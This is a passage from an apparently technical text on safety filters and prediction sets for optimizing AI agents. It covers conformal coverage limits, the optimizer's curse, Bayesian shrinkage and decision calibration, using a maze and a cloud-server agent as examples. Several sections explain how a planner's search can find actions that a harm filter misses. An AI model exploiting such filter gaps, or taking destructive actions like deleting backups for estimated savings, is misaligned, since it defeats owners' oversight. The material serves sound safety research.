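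The overlap between safe and hazardous cases is measured by grouping similar latent states and actions into cells, then finding the share of safe cases whose cell also contains a hazard. A filter that makes one decision per cell and accepts no recorded hazard must refuse at least this share of safe cases. A trained classifier can distinguish cases within a cell, so it may refuse fewer.

Their test was a simulated maze in which a ball had to reach a goal without touching the walls or a block, which changed position between episodes and was visible only in the images. They compared three designs, each with a threshold that lets through about 2% of hazards:

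| Where the safety labels enter | Overlap | Safe actions refused | Block hazards accepted | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A classifier on the world model's latent state | 96–97% | 30% | 15% | 39% |
| The training of the world model itself | 94–96% | 32% | 12% | 32% |
| A separate encoder trained only on safety | 44–46% | 16% | 3% | 72% |

Without a filter, the planner also reached 72% of the goals, but 48% of all episodes ended with the ball touching a wall or the block. The separate encoder reduced this to 7%. The world model's encoder had discarded the block's position because it wasn't needed to predict the encoder's own next latent state. The first filter therefore met its 2% limit on accepted hazards overall (marginal coverage) but accepted 15% of those caused by the block, so it lacked conditional coverage.

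A stricter limit that lowers the rate of missed hazards from 2% to 0.2% also raises the share of safe actions refused, from 30% to 67% in the first design and from 16% to 28% with the separate encoder. These figures come from one maze and one world model.

The 2% limit also holds only for random actions like those in the data, and Mootz and colleagues leave its extension to planned actions for future work. About 17% of the random actions were hazards, so the filter misses a hazard on roughly one random action in 300. If a planner used the filter during its search to screen 300 random actions, then picked the most valuable one that passed, the actions it chose from would include at least one missed hazard about 64% of the time. In the maze experiment, the planner searched without access to the filter's score, and the filter checked only the action that the planner proposed. Keeping the filter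 out of the search in this way, and limiting how often the planner may try again after a rejection, gives the planner fewer chances to find a miss.

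## What no distribution-free guarantee can promise

The maze filter in the previous section accepted 2% of all hazards but 15% of those caused by the block. An owner who reads such figures may ask for a guarantee on each action separately, so that for any server and any proposed change, the prediction set contains the true outcome with 95% probability. Split conformal prediction's marginal guarantee is distribution-free, meaning that it assumes nothing about the distribution the cases come from. No method can give a useful distribution-free guarantee for every input.

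### Coverage at every input

Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, and Lei and Wasserman (2012), in *Distribution Free Prediction Bands*, proved this for inputs that vary continuously, such as a server's average load. Take any procedure that turns n calibration cases and a new input x into a prediction set, and suppose that

P(outcome in the set | input = x) ≥ 1 − α

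for every possible distribution and almost every x. Then the expected length of the set is infinite at almost every x that has zero probability of recurring exactly. This happens even when the actual distribution is simple and well behaved.

The proof rests on the fact that a finite dataset can't rule out a different rule in a region too small to have been sampled. With 500 calibration cases and α = 5%, it goes roughly as follows:

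1. Suppose that for inputs in some region the procedure returns a set at most $1,000 wide in 10% of calibration draws.
2. Pick a part of that region with a probability of 1 in 100,000. Continuous inputs always allow this. All 500 cases miss this part with a probability of 99.5%.
3. Imagine a second world that differs only in this part, where savings are spread evenly between −$1 million and +$1 million.
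4. The calibration data look the same in both worlds unless a case falls in the altered part. In the second world the procedure therefore still returns a narrow set there in at least 9.5% of draws.
5. A set $1,000 wide contains at most 0.05% of that range, so the procedure misses the outcome almost 9.5% of the time, which breaks the 5% promise.

For the guarantee to hold in both worlds, the procedure can return narrow sets in at most 5% of draws. The same argument works for any finite width in place of $1,000, so the set must be infinitely long in at least 95% of draws.

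For a harm predictor, whose outcome is either "harm" or "no harm", Vovk shows that the prediction set must include each label in at least 95% of draws, so it must include "harm" that often even for a perfectly safe action. If the cloud agent acts only when the set excludes harm, it can take any given action in at most 5% of draws. It would do equally well with a procedure that ignores the data and returns both labels 95% of the time and an empty set otherwise.

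The theorem does not apply to inputs that recur. If the records contain the same command on the same type of machine hundreds of times, the builder can calibrate on those records alone. This helps only if the input is reasonably common. If its probability is one in a million, the same argument with 500 cases still shows that the set can be finite in at most about 5.05% of draws.

### Coverage on every region of a minimum size

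An owner might settle for a weaker guarantee that leaves very rare kinds of action unprotected. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2020) studied such a guarantee in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*. It requires coverage of 1 − α on every region of inputs whose probability is at least δ.

There is a simple way to reach it, which is to ask for marginal coverage of 1 − αδ. By the earlier bound for groups, an overall miss rate of αδ can't exceed α in any region that holds a share δ of the cases. Barber and colleagues proved that for continuous inputs no method does much better. Let L(p) be the shortest average set length that gives marginal coverage p, for someone who knows the true distribution. Any procedure that meets the target has an average length of at least

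the minimum, over c between 0 and 1, of (1 − α)/(1 − cα) × L(1 − cαδ).

This is never less than (1 − α) × L(1 − αδ), so with α = 5% a better method can reduce the length by at most 5%. Even that reduction comes from occasionally returning an empty set at random.

A thought experiment shows why the weaker target requires such wide sets. If we draw a long enough list of cases from the true distribution and then sample the data from that list, the sample looks like fresh draws and the procedure behaves as before. On the list, however, each input has only one outcome. The inputs whose outcomes are among the most extreme 0.1% therefore form a legitimate region with δ = 0.1%, and the sets must contain those extreme outcomes 95% of the time. The procedure can't tell which inputs they belong to, so it has to widen its sets generally.

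With α = 0.05 and δ = 0.001, the required marginal level is 1 − 0.00005, or 99.995%. Split conformal prediction uses the score at rank (n + 1) × 0.99995, rounded up. For n below 19,999, that rank is larger than n, so no such score exists and the prediction set is infinite. With exactly 19,999 calibration cases, the threshold is the largest error among them, so a single mislabelled record can determine it.

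The next table gives the cost for other values of δ, with α still at 5%. The last two columns show how far the shortest set extends on each side of the estimate if prediction errors have a standard deviation of $300.

| Smallest protected region δ | Marginal level needed | Fewest calibration cases | Normal errors | Student's t errors, 3 degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (marginal coverage only) | 95% | 19 | $588 | $551 |
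| 10% | 99.5% | 199 | $842 | $1,291 |
| 1% | 99.95% | 1,999 | $1,044 | $2,830 |
| 0.1% | 99.995% | 19,999 | $1,217 | $6,110 |
| 0.01% | 99.9995% | 199,999 | $1,369 | $13,200 |

If errors are normal, the owner mainly needs more data, since the sets only about double in width. If errors have heavy tails, the sets become useless for choosing between actions that save around $1,000. *Conditionality principle under unconstrained randomness* (2024) interprets the result in the same way, noting that informative sets are possible under this target, but always as a trivial corollary of unconditional prediction.

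### How small a region a search can settle in

An agent that takes the highest of N estimates picks an action from the top 1/N of the overall distribution of estimates about 63% of the time, so the region that matters shrinks as the pool grows. Of 20,000 ordinary calibration cases, about 200 fall in this region when the pool has 100 candidates, and about 20 when it has 1,000. With 100,000 candidates, the expected number is 0.2, and there is an 82% chance that the region contains no calibration cases. If a search builds candidates outside the ordinary distribution, adding more ordinary cases would not help.

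So the harder an agent searches, the less the data constrain the predictor's error at the action it chooses. That error need not be large, because the theorems concern the worst distribution and the worst region, while a real agent picks its region by its estimates rather than by where the predictor is most wrong. How strongly choosing by estimates favours overestimated actions depends on the predictor, as it did with Ma and Zhao's two linear models.

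In the proof's second world, the rule must also change abruptly in a tiny region. This is plausible for a server that crashes when it runs out of memory, but less plausible for storage fees proportional to the number of files.

The theorem of Barber and colleagues also assumes that coverage must hold on every region, however oddly shaped. An agent with a fixed predictor, choosing among candidates from the same source as the calibration data, needs coverage only on regions of the form "all actions with an estimate above t". How hard coverage is to guarantee depends on how rich the family of regions is. Barber and colleagues measure richness by the VC dimension, the largest number of points from which the family can pick out every subset. The VC dimension is 1 for regions above a threshold, since no threshold can pick out the lower of two estimates without the higher, and d + 1 for balls in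 a space of d settings.

If the VC dimension is at least 2n + 2 (using a version of the dimension that must hold for almost all sets of points), the full lower bound on length applies again to guarantees that cover all exchangeable data. If the dimension is small compared with δn/(log n)², a variant of split conformal prediction comes close to the narrowest sets of its type. For δ = 0.1%, that expression is about 0.2 with 20,000 cases, which is too few, and about 5.2 with a million. The theorem doesn't specify its constants, so these figures are only a rough guide.

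An assessor can use the impossibility results to reject a vendor's promise of 95% coverage for every single action, with informative sets and no assumptions. Such a promise is false or depends on an assumption that the vendor hasn't stated. The results don't give the error rate of a particular agent, which someone has to measure on the actions the agent chooses.

### Groups named in advance

*PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) describes weaker definitions of conditional coverage as a partial way around the impossibility. The simplest is coverage within each of finitely many groups that the builder names before looking at the calibration outcomes. The procedure computes a separate threshold from each group's calibration cases. Vovk proves that the miss rate in every group is at most α if the cases are exchangeable. With α = 5%, a group needs at least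 19 calibration cases before its prediction set can exclude any outcome, and Vovk advises keeping typical groups above about 100 cases.

Groups can also be defined by the outcome. Vovk tested this on a spam filter with a target error rate of 5%, averaging over eight random splits of the data. With a single threshold, the prediction sets missed the true label for 3.6% of legitimate emails and 9.1% of spam. With separate thresholds for the two labels, they missed it for just over 5% of each.

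Calibrating a harm predictor separately on harmful cases guarantees that its prediction set omits "harm" for at most 5% of harmful actions. This rules out a predictor that always answers "no harm". If 1% of ordinary actions cause harm, the builder needs about 10,000 records to find 100 harmful ones. The guarantee is still an average over ordinary harmful actions. At that 1% rate, at most 0.05% of ordinary actions are harmful and get a set without "harm", but by the earlier ceiling, an agent that compares 1,000 ordinary actions could choose one of these up to 39% of the time.

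A builder could also treat the top 0.1% of estimates as a separate group. Random sampling would take about 19,000 cases to find 19 in this group. Computing the estimates first and measuring outcomes only for actions in the group takes far fewer measurements. The prediction set for this group needs the 95th percentile of the group's own errors, not the 99.995th percentile of all errors. But the guarantee doesn't cover the agent's choice, because it holds only for a random member of the group.

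Dividing the whole input space into cells gives what Lei and Wasserman call local validity. This works for a few settings but quickly becomes impossible as more are added. Three settings with ten ranges each make 1,000 cells, which require 100,000 cases at 100 per cell. The 60-setting server from the section on surrogates would have 10^60 cells.

When groups overlap, Barber and colleagues give each action the largest threshold among the groups it belongs to, ignoring groups with too few calibration cases. This protects every group above the minimum size, but the largest threshold may be hard to compute if there are many groups.

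### Shifts named in advance

Instead of groups, a builder can list ways the mix of actions might change. Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees*, set the threshold by quantile regression, which estimates a chosen percentile of the errors as a function of the input. If the builder specifies a finite set of basis functions, the prediction sets keep their coverage under every shift whose likelihood ratio is a weighted sum of those functions. Coverage within groups is the special case in which each basis function equals 1 inside a group and 0 outside.

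For example, when the cloud agent takes the best of N candidates, the likelihood ratio is N·F^(N−1), where F is the share of ordinary actions with a lower estimate. That is 1 for a random choice, 2F for the best of two and 3F² for the best of three. With the basis functions 1 and F, the guarantee covers the first two rules and every mixture of them, but it doesn't cover the best of three until the builder adds F². An owner who raises the pool size after calibration can therefore lose the guarantee without changing the predictor. For one known selection rule, weighting the calibration cases to match is enough, as a later section explains.

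*Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) objects that the class of shifts is typically unknown, and that the stronger guarantee can make the prediction sets too large to be useful. Gibbs and colleagues also treat much richer classes that can represent practically any shift in the inputs, but for these their method gives an error bound instead of exact coverage.

All of this assumes that only the mix of inputs changes, while each input keeps the same distribution of outcomes. That fails if, for example, the agent has deleted the backups that used to make a disk deletion harmless. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) extends the approach to specified shifts in inputs and outcomes together. Its bound on the coverage error within a group is inversely proportional to the group's probability. With 10,000 calibration cases, α = 5% and 95% confidence, one of the bound's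 three terms alone allows an error of 28 percentage points for a group that makes up 10% of cases. For a group that makes up 0.1%, the bound is uninformative because it is far above 100%.

### Outcomes that change smoothly

A builder who can assume that similar inputs have similar distributions of outcomes can rule out the second world in the impossibility proof. Calibration cases near x then provide information about outcomes at x. Lei and Wasserman's method calibrates within cells that shrink as the data grow. They show that under such smoothness conditions its coverage approaches the target at every input, and that its marginal guarantee holds even if the assumption is wrong.

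The approach needs enormous amounts of data when there are many settings. In the worst case, the gap between the estimated set and the ideal one shrinks no faster than

(log n / n)^(1/(d + 2 + 1/β)),

where d is the number of settings and β describes how smooth the outcome's density is. With β = 1 and ignoring the logarithm, halving the gap takes 16 times as much data for one setting and about 8,000 times as much for ten. Lei and Wasserman themselves call the method unsuitable for problems with many inputs.

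Vovk notes that under the stronger assumption that outcomes follow a linear model with normal errors, exact coverage at every input is possible with a finite dataset. But that guarantee depends on the model being right, and a perfect fit to the data doesn't show that it is. The server surrogate that attributed every saving to the processor was also a linear model, and it fitted its records perfectly.

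Smoothness also doesn't make more calibration data a cure for every error. Min, Peng and Zou (2026), in *A unified theory of conditional coverage in conformal prediction with applications*, split the coverage error at an input into three parts:

- error in learning the score;
- sampling error from having finitely many calibration cases;
- mismatch between the calibrated threshold and the one that this input needs.

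If the builder uses one threshold for all actions, more calibration cases shrink the sampling error but leave the mismatch in place.

The same limits apply when an agent uses prediction sets to make decisions. In *Optimal Model Selection for Conformalized Robust Optimization* (Bao, Hu and colleagues, 2025), the agent takes the decision with the smallest worst-case loss over the prediction set. One version of the method guarantees, for a finite dataset, that the actual loss exceeds this worst case in at most a share α of cases on average. Bao and colleagues prove the guarantee for each input separately only in the limit of infinite data and under further assumptions.

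### Limiting how unevenly the errors fall

Lee and Ren (2025), in *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control*, propose a target that requires neither smoothness nor a limit to a few groups. Let m(x) be the probability that the set misses the outcome at input x. Marginal coverage limits only the average of m. L^k-coverage instead limits

(average of m^k)^(1/k) ≤ α.

With k = 1 this is the ordinary miss rate. Larger values of k give more weight to places with high miss rates, and as k grows the left-hand side approaches the highest miss rate anywhere. Lee and Ren mostly use k = 2.

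Applied to single inputs, this would run into the impossibility results again. The method therefore replaces m(x) with an average over a neighbourhood of x, or over another family of weightings that the builder chooses. For these averages the limit holds exactly, with a finite dataset and any distribution. With α = 5%, it allows the following:

| | Marginal coverage (k = 1) | L²-coverage (k = 2) |
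|---|---|---|
| Largest share of neighbourhoods with a miss rate of 50% or more | 10% | 1% |
| Largest share of neighbourhoods where the set always misses | 5% | 0.25% |

In general, the set always misses in at most a fraction α^k of neighbourhoods. Lee and Ren report that their sets were about as wide as ordinary conformal sets on problems where the ordinary sets already covered well everywhere, so the extra protection needn't make the sets much wider when errors are spread evenly.

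This is a real improvement for an agent with a modest pool, because its choices spread over more than 0.25% of the neighbourhoods. If a search settles in 0.1% of them, the prediction set could still be wrong every time. With k = 3 the limit falls to about 0.01%, but this stricter requirement generally needs wider sets. The neighbourhoods must also be small enough not to mix safe and dangerous actions.

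## Shrinking the estimates before choosing

The prediction sets of the previous section leave an estimate as it is and put a margin around it. The remedy that Smith and Winkler proposed corrects the estimate itself before the agent compares any actions. It treats the estimate as noisy evidence and combines it with a prior, a probability distribution that describes the true values of such actions before anyone has estimated them. Bayes' rule turns the two into a posterior distribution, and the agent ranks actions by the posterior mean,

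m(i) = E[μ(i) | all the estimates].

Suppose the true values scatter normally around an average m₀ with standard deviation τ, and the estimates have independent normal errors with standard deviation σ. Then

m(i) = m₀ + τ²/(τ² + σ²) × (V(i) − m₀).

The fraction is the shrinkage factor. It is 0.64 when m₀ = $500, τ = $400 and σ = $300, as in the earlier cloud example, so an estimate of $1,400 becomes $1,076. The same formula gives Rasmusen's minimum estimate of $1,281, which is the estimate with a posterior mean of $1,000.

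### Why no disappointment remains

Let i* be the action chosen by any rule that uses only the estimates.

1. Once the estimates are known, i* is fixed, so E[μ(i*) | all the estimates] = m(i*).
2. Averaging over the estimates gives E[m(i*) − μ(i*)] = 0.

Vilkkumaa and Liesiö note in *What Causes Post-Decision Disappointment?* (2022) that the proof works for any distributions. It also covers thresholds and retry loops, as well as the rule of choosing the highest estimate. But the posterior has to account for everything the rule uses. The harm score that gave every action 1% was correct on average across all actions, but the agent also used estimated savings to choose. A posterior that included the savings would have given the high-saving actions a higher risk.

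Ranking by posterior mean also leads to better choices. Let μ be an action's true value and m its posterior mean. If k is the action with the highest posterior mean and j is the choice of some other rule, then E[μ(k) − μ(j)] = E[m(k) − m(j)], which cannot be negative. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* gives this argument and also resolves an apparent paradox. A very wide prior leaves the estimates almost unchanged, yet the proof still implies zero expected disappointment. This result holds only if the true values really are that widely scattered, in which case noise rarely changes which action ranks first.

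### When shrinkage changes the choice

This example measures savings in hundreds of dollars above the average action, so m₀ = 0. With τ = σ = 1 and N = 100, the best estimate averages 3.55, but the true value of that action averages 1.77. The shrinkage factor is one half for every action, so shrinking doesn't change their order or the agent's choice. The correction still matters if the owner has set a minimum, such as 2. The best raw estimate almost always exceeds 2, but the best posterior mean does so only 21% of the time.

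Now let the prior variance be 4 and suppose the agent compares a familiar action with an unusual one:

| Action | Estimate | Standard deviation of the error | Shrinkage factor | Posterior mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 5 | 1 | 4/5 | 4.0 |
| Unusual | 7 | 3 | 4/13 | 2.15 |

The agent should take the familiar action, even though the unusual one has the higher estimate. Over many pairs with these noise levels, choosing by raw estimate gives an average true value of 0.75 and an average disappointment of 0.94. Choosing by posterior mean raises the average true value to 0.84 and reduces the average disappointment to zero.

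Subtracting a known bias from each estimate does not remove the need to shrink it. Vilkkumaa and Liesiö give an example with ten fairly accurate estimates that are too high by 2 on average and ten very noisy ones that are too high by only 0.1. Removing both biases lowers the average true value of the chosen alternative by about 0.40, because alternatives with noisy estimates are then chosen more often. In this example, shrinkage would keep 94% of the amount by which an accurate estimate exceeds the average, but only 1% for a noisy one.

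### Learning the prior

A builder rarely knows m₀ or τ. With a hierarchical prior, the builder treats them as unknown and learns about them from the estimates. Smith and Winkler's version shrinks each estimate towards a weighted average of the builder's prior guess and the pool's average estimate.

Suppose the owner expects the average candidate to save $500, with a standard deviation of $200, and ten estimates average $800. With τ = $400 and σ = $300, the pool's average gets a weight of 0.62, which moves m₀ from $500 to $685. An estimate of $1,400 then becomes $1,142, instead of the $1,076 it would be with m₀ = $500. With 100 candidates, the pool's average would get a weight of 0.94.

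The spread τ is harder to learn from one pool. With ten estimates, a one-standard-deviation sampling error in their variance moves the shrinkage factor from 0.64 to either 0.32 or 0.76. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025) describes a hierarchical model for randomized experiments that also lets the amount of shrinkage differ between experiments. In effect, this gives the prior heavier tails, so the model shrinks exceptional results less. That suits experiments with well-behaved errors but is risky if exceptional estimates usually come from a predictor's mistakes.

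Gelman, Rogard and Lu also used hierarchical models, but to estimate the value of a whole decision tree with many branches and two options in each. If the two options are always equally good and the errors have a standard deviation of $300, taking the higher estimate overstates each branch's value by $169 on average. Averaging over more branches doesn't reduce this bias.

Their other method was the parametric bootstrap. It treats the estimates as true values, simulates new noisy estimates around them, repeats the choice, and subtracts the simulated disappointment. Some gaps between the estimates are caused by noise, but the method treats them as real, so with two equally good options it removes only about 71% of the disappointment on average.

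Records of past decisions can supply a better prior, but they usually contain outcomes only for the actions taken. Vilkkumaa and Liesiö simulated 100 decisions in which the alternatives had an average true value of 3 and the estimates were too high by 0.2. Ordinary regression on the chosen alternatives gave 4.01 and 0.45 for these figures. The expectation-maximization algorithm also uses the estimates of the rejected alternatives. It alternates between inferring the likely true values of those alternatives and refitting the parameters, and it gave 3.00 and 0.22.

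They then applied the method to 5,610 highway contracts in California, where final costs exceeded the winning bids by a total of $2.77 billion. They attribute 67% of the overrun to selection (95% interval 49% to 82%) and 24% to systematic underestimation (0% to 45%). To separate the two, they used 131 projects with a single bidder, where there was nothing to select, and assumed that errors were similar in the other projects. A cloud agent's builder could create cases without selection by having the agent carry out some harmless actions picked at random.

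### If the prior is a guess

Luke Muehlhauser called the Bayesian solution "rather straightforward" in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* (2011). Christian Smith, who had worked on cost-effectiveness models at the charity evaluator GiveWell, disagreed in *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019). He considers the solution a wrong-way reduction, David Chapman's term for replacing a hard problem with a simple procedure that requires something people don't usually have, in this case the prior.

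Christian Smith accepts the correction for organizations with plenty of data on both estimated and realized values, but most charitable projects have no such data. He argues that assuming all outcomes are equally likely, or writing down an intuition as a probability distribution, makes a guess look like knowledge. He would rather look for options that seem good under several models, and fund projects whose results arrive soon enough to test those models.

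A partial reply is that a rough prior can still help, and that a builder can calculate the cost of getting it wrong. In the example with N = 100 and a true τ of 1:

| Assumed τ | Shrinkage factor | Average posterior mean of the chosen action | Average disappointment |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 1 | 3.55 | 1.77 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 2.84 | 1.06 |
| 1 (correct) | 0.5 | 1.77 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.71 | −1.06 |

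A prior that is twice as wide as it should be still removes 40% of the disappointment, but a prior with half the correct width makes the agent too pessimistic. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* suggests that people's priors are generally too wide, so some disappointment remains.

The builder can also check whether the choice depends on the prior. In the example of the familiar and unusual actions, the unusual one ranks higher only if τ exceeds 4.4, more than twice the assumed value. If the builder can rule out such a wide spread, the exact prior doesn't matter for this decision. If nothing in the records or the builder's knowledge of the system limits τ, Christian Smith's objection still applies.

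### If no hypothesis is right

Bayesian guarantees usually assume realizability, which means that at least one of the hypotheses the agent considers is true. Abram Demski argues in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* (2019) that this is unrealistic because the world is more complicated than any model an agent can use. If all the agent's candidate value functions are wrong, their weighted average is wrong too, and a strong enough search may exploit it just as badly.

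The two server surrogates from the section on learned models of value illustrate this. For a server with 80% less processor capacity and 30% less memory, the surrogate that counts only the processor cut predicts a saving of $1,600, and the one that counts only the memory cut predicts $600. Any weighted average lies between the two, but the true result is a loss of $150, because neither surrogate includes the cost of an imbalance. Equal weights would lead the search to cut both by the same amount, which happens to be right. But if the agent is not allowed to cut memory any further, it will keep cutting the processor.

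The error model can be wrong too. Suppose the predictor misreads one action in 500 and overstates its saving by $5,000, as in an earlier example, and the agent sees an estimate of $5,900. A model with only normal errors shrinks this to $3,956. A model that also allows for misreadings attributes the estimate to one and shrinks it to $756. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the tail of the distribution of the gap between measure and goal is critical, and that when the tail is long, optimizing the measure can work against the goal.

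Demski thinks calibrated learning, which corrects estimates that have repeatedly proved too high, handles ordinary disappointment better than Bayesian updating. It doesn't require any of the agent's hypotheses to be true, but it can't correct extreme estimates of a kind the agent has rarely seen.

Even if one of an agent's hypotheses is true, the agent may choose an action that is terrible under it. This can happen when the true hypothesis has a weight below one half and the action scores well enough under the others. Stuart Armstrong replied in the comments that this is less of a danger if the builder tells the agent how steep the losses are. Suppose deleting a disk saves $2,100 but has a 10% chance of destroying the only copy of customer data. If the agent values that loss at $5,000, deletion has an expected value of $1,600. If it values the loss at $1 million, the expected value is about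 −$98,000. Demski agreed that this information helps but doubted that it solves the whole problem.

### Shared errors and unfamiliar actions

If all the estimates are too high for the same reason, a hierarchical prior can make the pool of candidates look better than it is. In the example where ten estimates averaged $800 instead of the expected $500, an outdated price list could explain part of the difference. If the builder adds a possible shared error with a standard deviation of $200 to the model, the estimate of $1,400 shrinks to $1,044 instead of $1,142. Only measured outcomes can show how much of the difference is error, because the error also affects any further candidates estimated by the same predictor.

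Errors that grow with distance from the data are harder to correct for, because the builder must know how noisy each estimate is. Suppose the builder assumes that the unusual action with an estimate of 7 has an error of 1, like the familiar action, but its error is actually 3. Its posterior mean becomes 5.6 instead of 2.15, and the agent takes it even though the prior is correct. A search through many candidates will favour the ones whose noise the builder has underestimated.

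The builder could let the assumed error increase with distance from the records, but would have to guess how fast, as with the search limits for surrogates. The *AISC team report* (2023), written by participants in the research programme AI Safety Camp, similarly argues that the best actions usually lie away from the data, so the agent depends heavily on prior information about how reliable its estimates are there. It adds that computing the ideal posterior may be infeasible anyway.

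### Corrections that need no prior

Statisticians can correct the winner's estimate without assuming anything about the spread of true values. In *Inference on Winners* (2024), Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey do this by conditioning on the fact that the winner's estimate exceeded the runner-up's. With independent normal errors, their conditional method corrects the estimate to the true value at which the winner's estimate, given that it beat the runner-up's, would be equally likely to fall above or below the one observed.

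If the winner's estimate is $1,400, the runner-up's is $1,100 and σ is $300, the corrected value is $1,306. If the runner-up's estimate is $1,370 instead, the corrected value falls to about −$650. Each correction is as likely to be too high as too low, but after a near tie the result is useless to an owner. Zrnic and Fithian, in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (2024), note that the corresponding confidence intervals are also often very large when several candidates are competitive, and cite a proof that their expected length is infinite.

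Simultaneous intervals avoid this by covering all N true values at once, including the winner's. With independent normal errors and σ = $300, a 95% interval extends $588 on each side for one action, $840 for ten and about $1,040 for 100. The hybrid method of Andrews and colleagues uses simultaneous intervals to limit the length of the conditional interval. *Infer-and-widen, or not?* (2024) compares several such methods by width, because all reach the same coverage.

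Berman and colleagues found the hybrid intervals too wide in their simulated experiments. Their own method, adaptive empirical likelihood, reached the intended coverage in every setting they tried. They also found that correcting the bias can add so much noise that the owner can no longer tell whether the winner beats the current option. To minimize regret, they recommend choosing by the uncorrected estimates. This is consistent with the Bayesian result, because their treatments have equally noisy outcomes, and shrinking equally noisy estimates towards a common average doesn't change their order.

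The *Optimizer's Information Criterion* suits decisions that minimize a known cost over a data sample. Suppose an owner picks a server size x to minimize the average squared gap between x and daily demand, using n = 100 days of data. If demand has variance s², the cost averages 0.99s² on those days but 1.01s² on future days. The criterion estimates this difference, here 2s²/n, and adds it to the observed cost. It requires independent samples. It solves the optimization problem only once, while leave-one-out cross-validation solves it n additional times. In a test with 40 assets and 100 observations, the criterion identified the best setting for a portfolio method, while five-fold cross-validation overestimated the cost.

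Agents that learn by trial and error can use two separate estimates throughout training. Q-learning, a standard method, updates the value of an action using the highest estimated value in the next state, so each update tends to be too high. Van Hasselt's Double Q-learning keeps two sets of estimates learned from different data, and uses one to pick the best next action and the other to estimate that action's value. In his experiments, it converged faster than ordinary Q-learning.

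### Short lists and large searches

Posterior means suit an agent that compares a few dozen known actions, if the builder has measured the noise for each kind of action and has records from similar pools of actions. Of the corrections described here, only this one directly improves the choice among actions with unequal noise. If the builder has no defensible prior and the noise is about equal, the agent can rank actions by their raw estimates. The owner can then judge the winner using a fresh measurement or a simultaneous or hybrid interval.

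None of these methods is reliable when the search covers a large space. The search ends in a region where the builder has measured neither the noise nor the spread of true values, so the posterior mean depends mostly on assumptions. The *Optimizer's Information Criterion* requires a known cost function, which a search on a surrogate doesn't have. A new measurement still gives an unbiased estimate of the chosen design's value, but it doesn't help the search find a better design.

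Simultaneous intervals become too wide when there are many options. For the server with 10^60 configurations and σ = $300, they would extend almost $5,000 on each side, far more than any saving in these examples. They would also be valid only if the errors remained normal out to 16 standard deviations, which no amount of data could confirm.

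## Calibrating the predictor to the agent's decision rule

A posterior mean is right on average for whatever action the agent picks, but only if the prior and the assumed noise are right. A builder with enough measured outcomes can aim for the same property without a prior by correcting the predictor until, for each action, its predictions are right on average over the cases in which the agent takes that action. Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021) named this property decision calibration in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*.

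### Decision calibration and multicalibration

Suppose that each month the cloud agent either keeps a server's capacity, cuts it by a quarter or halves it. From the server's records x, a predictor computes p(x), the probabilities that next month's load will be low, medium or high. The owner knows the loss for every combination of load and action, and the agent takes the action a(x) with the lowest expected loss under p(x). Write the actual load as a vector Y, with a 1 for the level that occurs and a 0 for the other two. Decision calibration for this agent requires

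E[(Y − p(X)) · 1{a(X) = k}] = 0 for each action k,

where 1{…} equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if not. Over the months in which the agent halves a server, for example, the actual frequency of high load must match the average predicted probability.

The original definition covers many agents at once. It requires the average loss predicted from p(X) to equal the average actual loss for every loss function in a chosen family and every decision rule that is optimal for some loss in that family. If the family contains all losses with K actions, the definition is equivalent to requiring the per-action formula to hold for every such rule.

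For a single rule, the requirement is much weaker than ordinary calibration. Suppose the agent halves 1,000 servers. For 500 of them, the predictor gives a 2% chance of high load and the true rate is 6%. For the other 500, it gives 8% and the true rate is 4%. The average prediction and the average true rate are both 5%, so the predictor passes the test for this action, although neither prediction is right. It would fail under the original definition, because an agent with some other loss would treat the two groups differently.

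The weaker requirement makes the problem manageable. With ten possible outcomes and probabilities rounded to the nearest 10%, there are 92,378 possible predictions, and full calibration requires the right average for each one that occurs. An agent with one known loss and four actions needs only four averages to be right. Zhao and colleagues also show that some familiar checks test decision calibration for particular kinds of agents. For instance, comparing a classifier's confidence in its top answer with its accuracy does this for an agent that can only name an outcome or abstain at a fixed loss.

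Multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018, asks for calibration within groups of cases. For a list of groups G, it requires

E[Y − p(X) | p(X) = v, X in G] = 0 for every group G and every predicted value v.

Multicalibration groups cases by features that the builder lists, so the builder doesn't need to know what the agent will do. The predictor can still mislead an agent that chooses by a feature missing from the list. Decision calibration groups cases by the agent's action, pooling all the predictions that lead to it, so the predictor can still be wrong about any group that the agent's actions don't separate.

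The earlier harm score gives every action a 1% probability of harm, although unusual actions cause harm 9.1% of the time. It isn't multicalibrated if "unusual" is on the list of groups. But it does satisfy the original definition of decision calibration, which covers only rules that depend on the prediction alone. Such a rule can't distinguish between actions that all score 1%, and 1% is their correct average rate of harm. Zhao and colleagues note that a predictor that always returns the average outcome satisfies the definition trivially.

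The cloud agent also uses estimated savings, so its builder has to define the cases by what the agent does given every input to its choice. *High-Dimensional Prediction for Sequential Decision Making* (Noarov, Ramalingam and colleagues, 2023) allows this by letting the conditions depend on the context as well as the prediction.

### The correction algorithm

To calibrate a predictor to one known rule, the builder repeats these steps on calibration data:

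1. Run the rule on every case and record the action it takes.
2. For each action, average the outcome minus the prediction over the cases in which the agent takes that action.
3. Weight the size of each average by the share of cases with that action. If the weighted sizes add up to at most a tolerance ε, stop.
4. Otherwise, add each average to the predictions in the cases it came from, and adjust any result that is no longer a valid probability.
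5. Return to step 1, because the agent may now choose differently.

Each new case later goes through the same corrections in the same order. To cover all losses with K actions, Zhao and colleagues also search in each round for the rule with the largest total gap. Exact search is difficult, so they use a smooth approximation and gradient descent.

Step 5 is needed because a correction changes the predictions that the agent compares. When the correction raises the predicted harm of one kind of action, the agent switches to another kind, whose predictions may also be wrong.

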